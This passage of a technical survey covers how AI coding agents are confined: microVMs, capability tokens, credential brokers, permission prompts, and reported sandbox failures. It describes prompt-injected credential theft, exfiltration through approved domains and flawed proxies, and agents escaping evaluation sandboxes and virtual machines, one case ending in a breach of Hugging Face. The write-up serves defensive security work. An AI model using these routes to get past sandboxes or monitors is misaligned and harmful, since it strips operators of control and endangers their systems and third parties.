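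Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched in November 2026, avoid nesting in another way. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes*, explains that a customer's server, the parent, launches each sandbox and gives up some of its processors and memory to it. The sandbox then runs beside the parent, directly on AWS's Nitro hypervisor. AWS says this gives almost the same processor and memory performance as running without a sandbox. It doesn't charge extra for the feature.

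InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes each sandbox as a Firecracker microVM. This fits Vaughan-Nichols's account if Firecracker sets up the virtual machine while the Nitro hypervisor does the work KVM does elsewhere. Kubernetes users turn the feature on with one field in a workload's settings.

In isolated mode, a Nitro Sandbox protects the parent and neighbouring workloads from the program inside. Confidential mode also protects the program from the parent's administrators and supports attestation, in which the sandbox supplies cryptographic evidence of what it is running before another service releases a key to it. Confidential mode helps a company that handles other people's secrets, but it does not limit the agent any more than isolated mode does.

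InfoQ reports three limits from AWS's documentation:

- **No GPU passthrough.** An agent that trains or runs models on a GPU needs a different sandbox.
- **At most five sandboxes per virtual processor.** A server with 16 virtual processors can hold 80. This could restrict a service whose agents spend most of their time waiting for a model to reply.
- **Half the compute on servers with simultaneous multithreading.** Such a server with 16 virtual processors has eight cores, and its sandboxes get the equivalent of eight virtual processors. The likely reason is that AWS leaves each core's second thread idle so that two sandboxes never share a core. AWS's Graviton processors don't use multithreading, so this limit should not affect them.

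Giving an agent its own kernel also changes which parts must be trusted. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* lists the hypervisor, a security chip and the Nitro Cards, which are separate computers in the same server that handle storage and networking. Moving this work to the cards reduces the amount of code in the hypervisor, but the cards must still work correctly. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that AWS has formally verified one part of the hypervisor.

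### What the extra kernel costs

Most published figures for start-up time and memory come from companies with a commercial interest in them. The table lists each figure's source and what is known about the test set-up. All of the sandboxes also depend on the processor and firmware.

| Sandbox | Start-up | Extra memory | Source and set-up | Other trusted components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | About 30 ms | – | Wang and Zheng, approximate figure | Host kernel, `bwrap` |
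| Rootless Docker | About 300 ms | – | Wang and Zheng, approximate figure | Host kernel, Docker's daemon, runc |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | – | Wang and Zheng, approximate figure | Host kernel, Sentry, gofer, `runsc` |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | – | Wang and Zheng, approximate figure | Host kernel with KVM, Firecracker, jailer |
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms | Under 5 MiB | Firecracker's website, set-up not stated | As above |
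| Firecracker in a rented virtual machine | Under 1 second | – | Mato, full browser session on AWS | As above, plus AWS's hypervisor and hardware |
| Docker Sandboxes | Seconds | – | Docker, general description | System's hypervisor, Docker's monitor and proxy |
| Kata with QEMU and eight GPUs | Minutes, after tuning | – | KubeFM, Clipp's GPU service | Host kernel with KVM, QEMU, Kata, GPUs |
| Conventional virtual machine | Over 5 seconds | Over 300 MiB | Browserbase, general estimate | Host kernel with KVM, monitor such as QEMU |

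The times in these rows aren't directly comparable, because Firecracker's boot time ends when the guest's first program starts, while Mato's figure includes the time to get a browser working. Sources also disagree about the same technology. Browserbase says that a container starts in 50 milliseconds, a sixth of the time that Wang and Zheng give for rootless Docker. The figures support the rough conclusion that a small microVM can start about as quickly as a container, but they can't be used to rank products whose times are close.

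Firecracker's 5 MiB is the monitor's overhead and excludes the guest's own memory. A thousand microVMs would add less than 5 GiB of overhead, but if each guest had 512 MiB of memory, together they could use 500 GiB. AWS designed Firecracker to let an operator allocate more total memory and processor time to guests than the server has, on the assumption that they won't all use their full share at once. That assumption would fail if a thousand agents compiled code at the same moment.

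An operator can avoid most of the start-up delay by keeping one microVM for a whole session and running every command in it. The commands then share a kernel and a disk, so a malicious test can alter the compiler or shell that the agent uses an hour later. A new microVM for each command would prevent this if the operator also controls which files carry over. However, an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute would spend several seconds of each minute waiting for kernels to boot.

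## How do capability tokens limit what an agent can do outside its sandbox?

A microVM can keep an agent away from the host, but it can't control what the agent does on an outside service that accepts the agent's credentials. Suppose ana asks the agent to fix a failing test and push the change to the project's repository on a hosting service. If the agent has ana's usual access token, any program in the sandbox may be able to use it to delete branches or alter other projects without escaping the sandbox. The agent needs a credential that covers only this job. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that names a resource and the actions its holder may take on it.

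### References and access lists

The idea of a capability token comes from operating systems. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn (1966) introduced the word "capability" in a design for computers that run several people's programs at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies the permitted actions, such as reading only or reading and writing. A program refers to a segment by the position of its entry in the list, so it can't refer to a segment that isn't listed. Programs can't forge entries because the system's trusted core maintains the list. Linux capabilities share little with this design except the name, because they are a fixed set of broad privileges and can't be used to grant access to just one file.

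Most operating systems instead give each resource an access list, which records which users may do what with it. To open a file, a program supplies only the file's name, and the kernel checks whether the program's user has permission. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, because the program uses its authority without selecting it. Unconfined test code has this kind of authority over ana's SSH key.

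Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ once programs start, stop and pass access to each other, although both can record the same permissions at any one moment. An access list needs a name for everyone on it, so in practice it names user accounts, not individual runs of a program, and cannot distinguish ana from ana's agent. A program can, however, give a capability to a single run of another program. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that the two approaches are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, 2016).

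### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, and the records were lost.

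The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its operators, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could reject writes to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject writes to the whole directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there.

With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user supplies a reference to the output file. The user can't supply a reference to the billing file because they don't have one. The compiler needs no rule about file names, because each reference both identifies a file and grants access to it.

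Open files on Linux work in nearly this way. When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a number called a file descriptor, which represents the open file and the permitted kind of access. In *The Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture on the compiler problem, a launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. A process can't gain access to a new file by guessing a number, because the kernel looks up each number in that process's own table. The process has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. An agent can therefore still use a file that its runtime leaves open, even inside Bubblewrap or under Landlock. Miller and colleagues stop short of calling descriptors true capabilities, because ordinary access rules govern the sockets that processes use to pass them.

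An agent with ana's usual token is a confused deputy too. It reads ana's request and text that strangers wrote, and it uses the same token to act on either. If a comment in the repository leads it to delete a branch, the hosting service receives a valid request from ana's account.

Capabilities help less with an agent than with the compiler, which could always distinguish the user's output. Planted text can lead an agent to misuse a capability that ana meant it to have. The harm still can't exceed what the agent's capabilities allow, so narrower capabilities reduce the possible harm.

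### Narrowing a repository token

The trusted core of an operating system can guard a list of capabilities, but a hosting service has no control over the memory of ana's computer. Its token therefore has to be a string that anyone can copy, and cryptography has to prevent forgery. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the service.

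A macaroon uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Anyone with the key can easily recompute the value. Without the key, it is infeasible to find the value for a new message or to recover the key from a value.

The service has a secret root key, K. To create a macaroon, it picks an identifier, id, and computes the first signature, s0 = HMAC(K, id). Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key: s_i = HMAC(s_(i−1), restriction_i).

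Suppose that at 14:00 the service issues a token for ana's repository. The agent runtime, which is outside the sandbox, narrows it to one branch and one hour:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = ana/project")   # added by the service
s2 = HMAC(s1, "branch = fix-tests")         # added by the runtime
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 15:00")               # added by the runtime
```

The runtime gives the agent the identifier, the three restrictions as readable text, and s3. It does not pass on the earlier signatures.

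When the agent pushes its work, it sends the whole token with the request. The service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s3. It then checks the request against every restriction. A push to `fix-tests` at 14:20 succeeds. A push to `main` fails the branch restriction, and a push at 15:05 fails the time restriction.

The agent can't remove the time limit. If it deletes the text and still sends s3, the service computes s2 and the signatures don't match. The agent would have to send s2, but it has only s3, and it can't work back from s3 to s2, the HMAC key that produced it. Changing 15:00 to 23:00 also fails, because the agent would need s2 to compute the new signature.

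The agent needs only s3 to add a restriction. Before handing the token to a helper program, it could compute s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation = read") and pass on s4, and the helper could then read but not push. Adding "branch = main" would not widen the token's access, because every restriction must hold and no branch satisfies both that restriction and the existing branch restriction.

These restrictions work only if the runtime keeps the earlier signatures secret. If the tests can read s1 from an environment variable, they can use it to build a token with no branch or time limit.

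The token also permits anything that its restrictions don't rule out. Ana's runtime didn't limit the operations, so the agent may be able to delete `fix-tests` as well as push to it. Birgisson and colleagues point out that a service can create this problem later by adding a delete operation, which existing tokens don't exclude. They suggest that the service refuse the new operation unless the token was issued after the change.

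A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, Ana might want a person to approve each push. The runtime would choose a new key and put two encrypted copies of it in the restriction, one for an approval service and one for the hosting service. After a person approves, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which might last only a minute, and the agent sends both macaroons with the push. The hosting service checks the second macaroon with its own copy of the key, so it doesn't need to contact the approval service.

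### Letting other services check a token

Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who knows K can create a macaroon with any rights. This is fine when a hosting service checks its own tokens, but sharing K with several companies would be risky. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents across services, describes macaroons as a good fit for simple cases within one trust domain, where everyone who checks tokens is trusted.

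Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead. A private key makes signatures, and the matching public key can only check them. The token's first block states the initial rights and contains a new public key. The service signs this block with its root private key, and the holder receives the private key that matches the new public key. To add a restriction, the holder writes another block containing another new public key, and signs it with the private key that matches the previous block's public key. The next holder receives only the newest private key, so it can add blocks but can't remove the last one and replace it. Any service with the root public key can check the whole chain.

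Biscuit's restrictions use a variant of Datalog, a logic language. This one allows only reading a single file:

```
check if resource("/a/file1.txt"), operation("read");
```

In the documentation's example, adding this restriction increases the token's size from 249 to 385 bytes. A block can also state facts, so a dishonest holder might append a claim to more rights. Biscuit prevents this by evaluating the token's rights in the context of the first block, which the holder can't alter. The project is still active, and its host, the Eclipse Foundation, lists version 6.0.0 in June 2025 and a progress review in July 2026.

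Public-key signatures take longer to compute than HMACs. On a processor that was already old in 2014, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, an older public-key method. Biscuit uses newer signature methods, and even half a millisecond would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because most services accept neither format. *AIP* describes OAuth as the most widely deployed authorization framework and notes that the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow it. Only the authorization server that issues the token can set its scope. If that server doesn't offer a token limited to a single branch, the operator has to enforce the limit elsewhere.

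### What a stolen token still allows

A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it. If malicious test code sends ana's token to a stranger, the stranger can push to `fix-tests` from anywhere until 15:00. The token gives no access to `main`, but a push to a side branch can still do harm because many projects automatically run the code on every new branch, sometimes with other credentials available.

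The sooner a token expires, the less time a thief has to use it. But a long job will then need new tokens as it runs, and the program that requests them must be outside the sandbox, or the thief could request them too.

Revoking a token ends it early. A service that keeps a database of token identifiers can delete the entry, and the token then fails its next check. Revocation is harder with Biscuit, whose documentation states that it needs "external state management". A service that checks tokens with only the public key cannot detect that ana has cancelled one. Operators therefore have to balance quick revocation against checks that need no outside contact. Birgisson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the token requires a recent proof from a revocation service, and each proof expires within seconds or minutes.

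An operator can also bind a token to one sandbox, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. The simplest way is to accept requests only from a specified network address, but sandboxes on one server often share an outgoing address, so this may not distinguish ana's sandbox from another customer's. A stronger restriction requires the sender to sign each request with a private key. If that key is a file in the sandbox, malicious code can steal it along with the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a separate module that holds the keys and returns only results, so no key appears in the text the model processes. Even then, malicious code inside the sandbox may be able to get signatures from the module while the job is running.

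*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes signed tokens that specify an agent, a session, an action, a resource, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each request with the token and checks whether the token has been revoked and how many calls remain.

An agent can also pass a token to another agent. The new token must cover the same action and resource as its parent token, allow no more calls than the parent, expire no later and permit fewer further transfers. If ana's agent has 20 calls until 15:00 and may allow two transfers in a row, a helper could receive 5 calls until 14:30 and one further transfer. Reducing the number of transfers allowed at each step keeps any chain short. But these rules compare each new token only with its parent, so by themselves they would let the agent give 20 calls to each of several helpers. To cap the total, the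 gateway would have to count the helpers' calls against the parent token's limit.

### Keeping the real credential outside

Ana can avoid giving the agent a valuable credential by using a broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the credential and adds it to approved requests. Miller and colleagues describe the same arrangement inside an operating system. Alice lets Bob use a resource temporarily by giving him a forwarder that passes his messages to the resource. She can end his access at any time by stopping the forwarder. A broker lets Ana cut off the agent's access to any service in the same way, even if the service's own tokens are broad and hard to revoke.

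Claude Code on the web, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in a cloud sandbox, uses a broker for Git. The Git program in the sandbox has a credential made for the broker, not the user's GitHub token. According to Anthropic, when the agent pushes, the broker verifies this credential and inspects the request, for example to check that it pushes only to the configured branch. The broker then attaches the user's token and sends the request to GitHub. This limits the agent's pushes to one branch, even if the user's token covers every branch.

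Tracekit Box, which Ghosh (2026) presented in October, applies brokering to web requests in general. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card and, like Anthropic's sandbox runtime, can give programs a placeholder instead of the real credential. Suppose ana needs the agent to use GitHub's API.

1. On the host, ana gives Tracekit Box the GitHub token and binds it to one host name, `api.github.com`, and one field of the request, the `Authorization` header.
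2. A program in the microVM sends a request containing the placeholder. The only route out is a socket to a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy refuses local addresses, as Anthropic's does by default. A separate program, the signer, decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of the decision.
4. The proxy swaps in the real token and sends the request. If the reply contains the token, the proxy blanks it out.

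If the program puts the placeholder in a different header, the proxy blocks the request. By default, the proxy can't read encrypted traffic to approved hosts that have no credential bound to them. A placeholder could leave the sandbox in that traffic, but it would be useless to whoever received it.

The proxy holds a connection to any host that isn't on the approved list for up to two minutes while it waits for a person to allow it. Changes to the project leave the microVM as a patch. The signer decides on each file, and files that control automation, such as build workflows, also need the operator's explicit consent. This reduces the risk that the agent will plant something for ana's own tools to run later.

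The binding to a host and a header does not limit what the agent can ask GitHub to do. If ana's token can delete repositories, the agent can delete them without seeing the token. Anthropic's Git broker enforces a limit on branches, but it has to interpret Git requests to do so. Tracekit Box works with any web service because it checks less, which is why ana should still give it the narrowest token GitHub offers.

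Ghosh ran 13 scripted checks of the system on a real microVM, and all passed. In one, the real token reached its approved server in the right header while the microVM contained only the placeholder. Fuzzing found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real credential to another site while the record named only the approved one. This flaw shows the risk of using a broker, which keeps credentials away from the agent but puts them in one program that reads whatever the agent sends. In Ghosh's system, that program has about 4,600 lines of code.

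Ghosh acknowledges that no capable agent has yet tried to break out of Tracekit Box. This first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer, so a flaw in Firecracker would expose more of the host.

### Access that outlasts its task

An expiry time is a guess about how long a job will take. If the agent fixes ana's test in ten minutes, it can still use the token for another fifty. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes PORTICO, a system that withdraws access when the part of the task that needed it ends.

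PORTICO sits between the model and its tools. For each task, an operator writes a contract that lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, the events that end them and the actions that are always forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, the permitted actions and the current grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and refuses any attempt to use it. A request for the packaging notes always fails because no rule covers them.

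PORTICO extends or ends a grant based on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO launched or a decision by an authenticated person. The model can't extend its access by stating that it needs more time, or end a grant by stating that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issues the same permissions at the same moments but never withdraws them. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model.

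| Result | PORTICO | Permissions never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the task | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Runs that could reread a file after access should have ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden late writes carried out, scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden late actions carried out, live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The late actions in the last row were changes to files and Git data, and network requests. The gap between the columns is expected, since only one version withdraws access. The results confirm that PORTICO works as intended, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

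The task completion figures are more informative because they show how much the limits reduce the agent's success. On 37 coding tasks, run five times each, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools and paths. With only the initial permissions and no way to request more, the success rate fell to 21%. In a test on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version that never withdrew permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early, and the model sometimes didn't request it again.

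PORTICO also prevented every forbidden action in 85 runs designed to tempt the agent, while 82% of runs under the fixed list included a forbidden action. The same contracts defined both the rules and the scoring, so the test did not measure whether an operator would write a good contract. Santos-Grueiro also did not measure how long contracts take to write.

Withdrawing a handle does not remove what the model has already read, so an agent that reads a password during an approved step still has it afterwards. PORTICO controls only requests that go through its tools. It may approve a test command, but it doesn't check each file that the test code opens, so the sandbox still has to control that access.

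### An approved domain grants everything reachable there

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a separate token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting those credentials. Cowork's network proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's service, `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without it.

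Anthropic reports that an outsider found a way to send files out through this approved domain. The proxy checked where a request was going but not whose account it would use, so files from the user's folder could end up in a stranger's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked correctly, and none of the user's credentials were stolen.

Narrowing the user's token could not have prevented this, because the upload didn't use it. A token limits only the requests made with it. Ana's macaroon keeps its holder off `main`, but if the sandbox can reach the hosting service, the agent could use someone else's token to copy Ana's code into that person's repository.

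Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, which passes requests to its service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the service fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The fix therefore also depends on the guest's kernel to keep the agent's programs from tampering with the proxy.

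Anthropic now regards a list of approved domains as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent every function reachable there. On a code-hosting service, that may include creating public repositories, posting comments and uploading files. Some services also pass data on to other hosts. Ghosh's example is a download server for packages in the Go programming language, which contacts whatever host a package's name specifies. An agent that can reach only this server could still send data to a site of its choice. Tracekit Box does not prevent this, and Ghosh's remedy is to approve fewer hosts.

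### What the limits depend on

A token's limits depend first on its issuer. If the hosting service gives ana's runtime more access than it requested, the token will grant that extra access even if every signature is valid. Someone who steals a macaroon's root key can create unlimited tokens, and every server that checks macaroons needs that key or a way to obtain it. A server that only checks Biscuit tokens stores no secret that would let a thief forge one.

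The service also has to apply the restrictions correctly. Birgisson and colleagues cite security proofs for three ways of building macaroons, but those proofs concern the cryptography. They don't show that the service correctly works out which branch a push will change, and neither would a proof about an agent's declared permissions. If the service checks the branch for pushes but not for renames, a valid token might let the agent replace `main`.

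The stronger credentials, such as s1 and the tokens a broker holds, must stay where the agent's programs can't read them. They can't be in the project directory, any other file the sandbox exposes, or inherited environment variables.

Finally, the sandbox has to close the routes that don't involve the token. If ana's SSH key is readable in the sandbox and the network is open, the agent can ignore the macaroon and push to `main` with the key.

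## How have the sandboxes of deployed agents held up?

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it confines its three main agent products and where the confinement failed. The account includes only the failures that Anthropic knew of and chose to publish, but it covers three quite different sandboxes, and Anthropic admits several embarrassing mistakes.

### Three products, three sandboxes

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, can write code and run it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. Because the code runs there, the sandbox has to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers isolated from one another. Anthropic's engineers trusted gVisor and seccomp, which had faced capable attackers for years, and concentrated their review on the newer software around them. The drawback is that Claude can't reach files on the user's computer or keep a workspace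 between sessions.

Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, shell and network. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because developers can read a shell command and judge its risk, but within weeks users were tiring of the prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt, Apple's built-in equivalent, on macOS. Both start quickly, and most commands can run inside them without a prompt.

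Claude Cowork's users do general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to know whether a shell command is safe. It wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on users making that judgment, so it chose a full virtual machine, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. Users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion.

At first, the agent runtime also ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so no program outside could grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead it to run a command without a sandbox.

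Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the runtime to the host and left only code execution inside. It says this weakened security only a little, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach. Anthropic also moved the local tool servers to the host, which are programs that connect the agent to resources such as a database on the same computer. These now run like any other software the user installs, so the agent can trigger actions that the virtual machine doesn't confine.

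### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These figures don't measure how often users wrongly approve a request, because if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 of them. Testing whether users are paying attention requires showing them a dangerous request.

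Anthropic hired a research company to test whether people would refuse a dangerous command at an approval prompt. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. But the drop during a session is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people down.

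The study also supports Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a model reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, far better than the testers did, but a sandbox would still have to contain the damage from the roughly one in nine it let through.

The other widely quoted figure is that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. This does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, since a sandbox that permitted everything could remove every prompt.

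If a developer's prompts drop from 100 a day to 16, the developer may read those 16 more carefully, and the testers' results give some reason to hope so. The other 84 actions now run without review, so their safety depends on whether the sandbox's limits are right and whether it enforces them.

Many people have neither safeguard. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Among the 68 agent users in the SideKernel survey by Prasakis, fewer than half said they had ever used a sandbox:

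| Use of a sandbox | People | Share of agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one and stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

A third of the agent users in this convenience sample worked in security, and Prasakis thinks the rate of sandbox use is probably much lower among developers in general. But some of the 35 people who had "never used" a sandbox may have been using one, since seven of them said the one built into their agent was sufficient.

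Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had not considered it, which was the most common reason. Current and former users complained most often about networking and about having to set up their tools and logins again. Such problems affect security because they lead people to loosen a sandbox or turn it off.

### Project files that take effect outside the sandbox

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let Claude Code act on material from a project folder before the user had answered "Do you trust this folder?" A hostile project could therefore run commands on a developer's computer as soon as the developer opened the project. Check Point, a security company that reported flaws of this kind, says an attacker could also steal the user's Anthropic API key, which might give access to files shared by a whole team.

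In these cases the commands ran outside Bubblewrap and Seatbelt, so neither sandbox failed. Anthropic's fix was to read a project's settings only after the user has accepted the folder.

A sandboxed agent can also create such a file itself. Pillar Security found this weakness in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* (July 2026). The agent wrote a file in the project folder, as its sandbox allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. Three vendors issued fixes. Docker's advice to review Git hooks and build scripts after each session addresses the same danger, but the reviewer has to know which files the outside programs will act on.

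### Data sent out through permitted routes

In Anthropic's February 2026 internal exercise with the hostile email, the text the employee pasted into Claude Code looked like an ordinary request for help with a task. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and in 24 runs Claude sent the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address.

Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but in this case the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. A file limit that hid the credentials or a network limit that blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

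A network limit doesn't stop data from leaving through an approved address. Cowork's proxy let files reach a stranger's Anthropic account this way. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter could also let data leave through an approved server. At the time, no patch was available and there were no known attacks.

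Logs may not reveal such a theft. Anthropic notes that when hostile content steers an agent into sending data out, the logs show only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore inspects the results of tool calls before the model reads them, which adds delay and still misses some attacks.

### Proxies that the vendors wrote themselves

The proxy that enforces Claude Code's network limits has had at least two serious flaws of its own, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*:

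| Flaw | Result | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of a setting meant to block all traffic | The sandbox allowed all traffic | 26 November 2025 |
| Wrong reading of some host names | Programs could reach hosts that the policy did not allow | End of March 2026 |

The first flaw, described in GitLab's advisory, was worst for the most cautious users. The second was present for more than five months, starting from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025.

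Aonan Guan, a researcher who reported the second flaw, complains that Anthropic did not warn users about either. Anthropic gave the first flaw a public identifier, but attached it to the underlying library, which many Claude Code users have never heard of. It gave the second flaw none. Anthropic replied that its security team had found the second flaw and published the fix before Guan's report arrived. This doesn't answer Guan's point that teams relying on the sandbox had no way to learn that the limit had been off, and so no reason to check whether any data had left.

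Together with Cowork's proxy, this makes three failures in network software that Anthropic wrote. A new proxy starts with few users and reviewers, and it has to interpret input that a hostile program may have written.

### Flaws in standard components, and late patches

Widely used components fail too, as the three runc flaws of 2025 showed. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel's encryption interface. It let an ordinary process alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which containers on the same host can share. The next day, Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, published *Security Update* (2026) to tell customers how the flaw affected its systems. Docker's default filter now blocks the interface.

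E2B, which runs each customer's sandbox in a Firecracker microVM, announced that Copy Fail did not affect it. It said that each sandbox has its own kernel and that it builds those kernels without the faulty code. E2B sells microVMs and so benefits from this claim, but separate kernels do limit the damage by design, because an attacker who used the flaw inside a microVM would control only the guest's kernel.

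A fix for a component protects a machine only once it is installed. The component's developers write the fix, a Linux distribution packages it, and an operator installs it, often with a restart that interrupts running work. In the meantime, anyone who reads the public fix can learn where the flaw is. Agents that can analyse software make this delay more dangerous, because they can study a fix in hours.

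Delay contributed to the year's best-known failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. A recently disclosed Linux flaw also gave the agents root access to a machine beneath OpenAI's test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

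In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets out repairs that assume any single layer may fail:

- **Virtual machines.** High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- **Two network boundaries.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and a separate set applies across the cluster. A compromised workload should not be able to change its own network limits.
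- **Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that they don't offer a less protected way out.
- **Automated tests.** OpenAI's own models will regularly look for weaknesses in its software, services and settings.
- **Sensors and shutdown.** New sensors on the hosts will look for suspicious behaviour, and staff will be able to stop evaluations quickly by type of workload, agent or task.

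The third measure applies most widely, because many operators give a sandbox no direct internet access but let it use an internal package server or cache. That server is part of the trusted computing base and needs the same care as the sandbox.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on their laptops to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When companies considered Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't show what the agent was doing. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single process. The software can detect that process but can't inspect the programs and files inside the virtual machine.

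The cause is the same separation that keeps the agent away from the host. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but concedes that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. Security software inside the guest could record more, but an agent that gained root there might switch it off or falsify its reports. An operator who wants a dependable record therefore has to collect some of it outside the guest, for instance at the network proxy, although records made there contain less detail about what each program did.

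A record is also useful only if someone acts on it. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now plans to have staff pause such work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### Did the standard components hold?

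Anthropic concludes that across its products "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". This fits the failures it describes up to May 2026, but those failures are weaker evidence of how well the primitives would withstand a sustained attack. An attacker who can send files out through an approved domain has no reason to spend weeks looking for a flaw in the hypervisor, so the hypervisor may have held partly because attackers had easier routes.

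Artem Dinaburg tested the harder route in August. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong security skills, escaped Dinaburg's ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times. Dinaburg updated the software after each of the first two attempts, then tried Firecracker as well:

| Software on the host | Location of the flaws | Result |
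|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, without a recent kernel fix | Host's kernel | Host crashed |
| Debian 12 with its latest updates | QEMU's networking library | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and networking library, with few features | QEMU, its networking library and KVM | Escape |
| Firecracker | Host's kernel | Host crashed, no escape |

Dinaburg counts the first result as an escape, reasoning that the agent would have succeeded with a little more work. Without it, there were still two escapes, which is enough to show that an ordinary virtual machine may not contain such a model.

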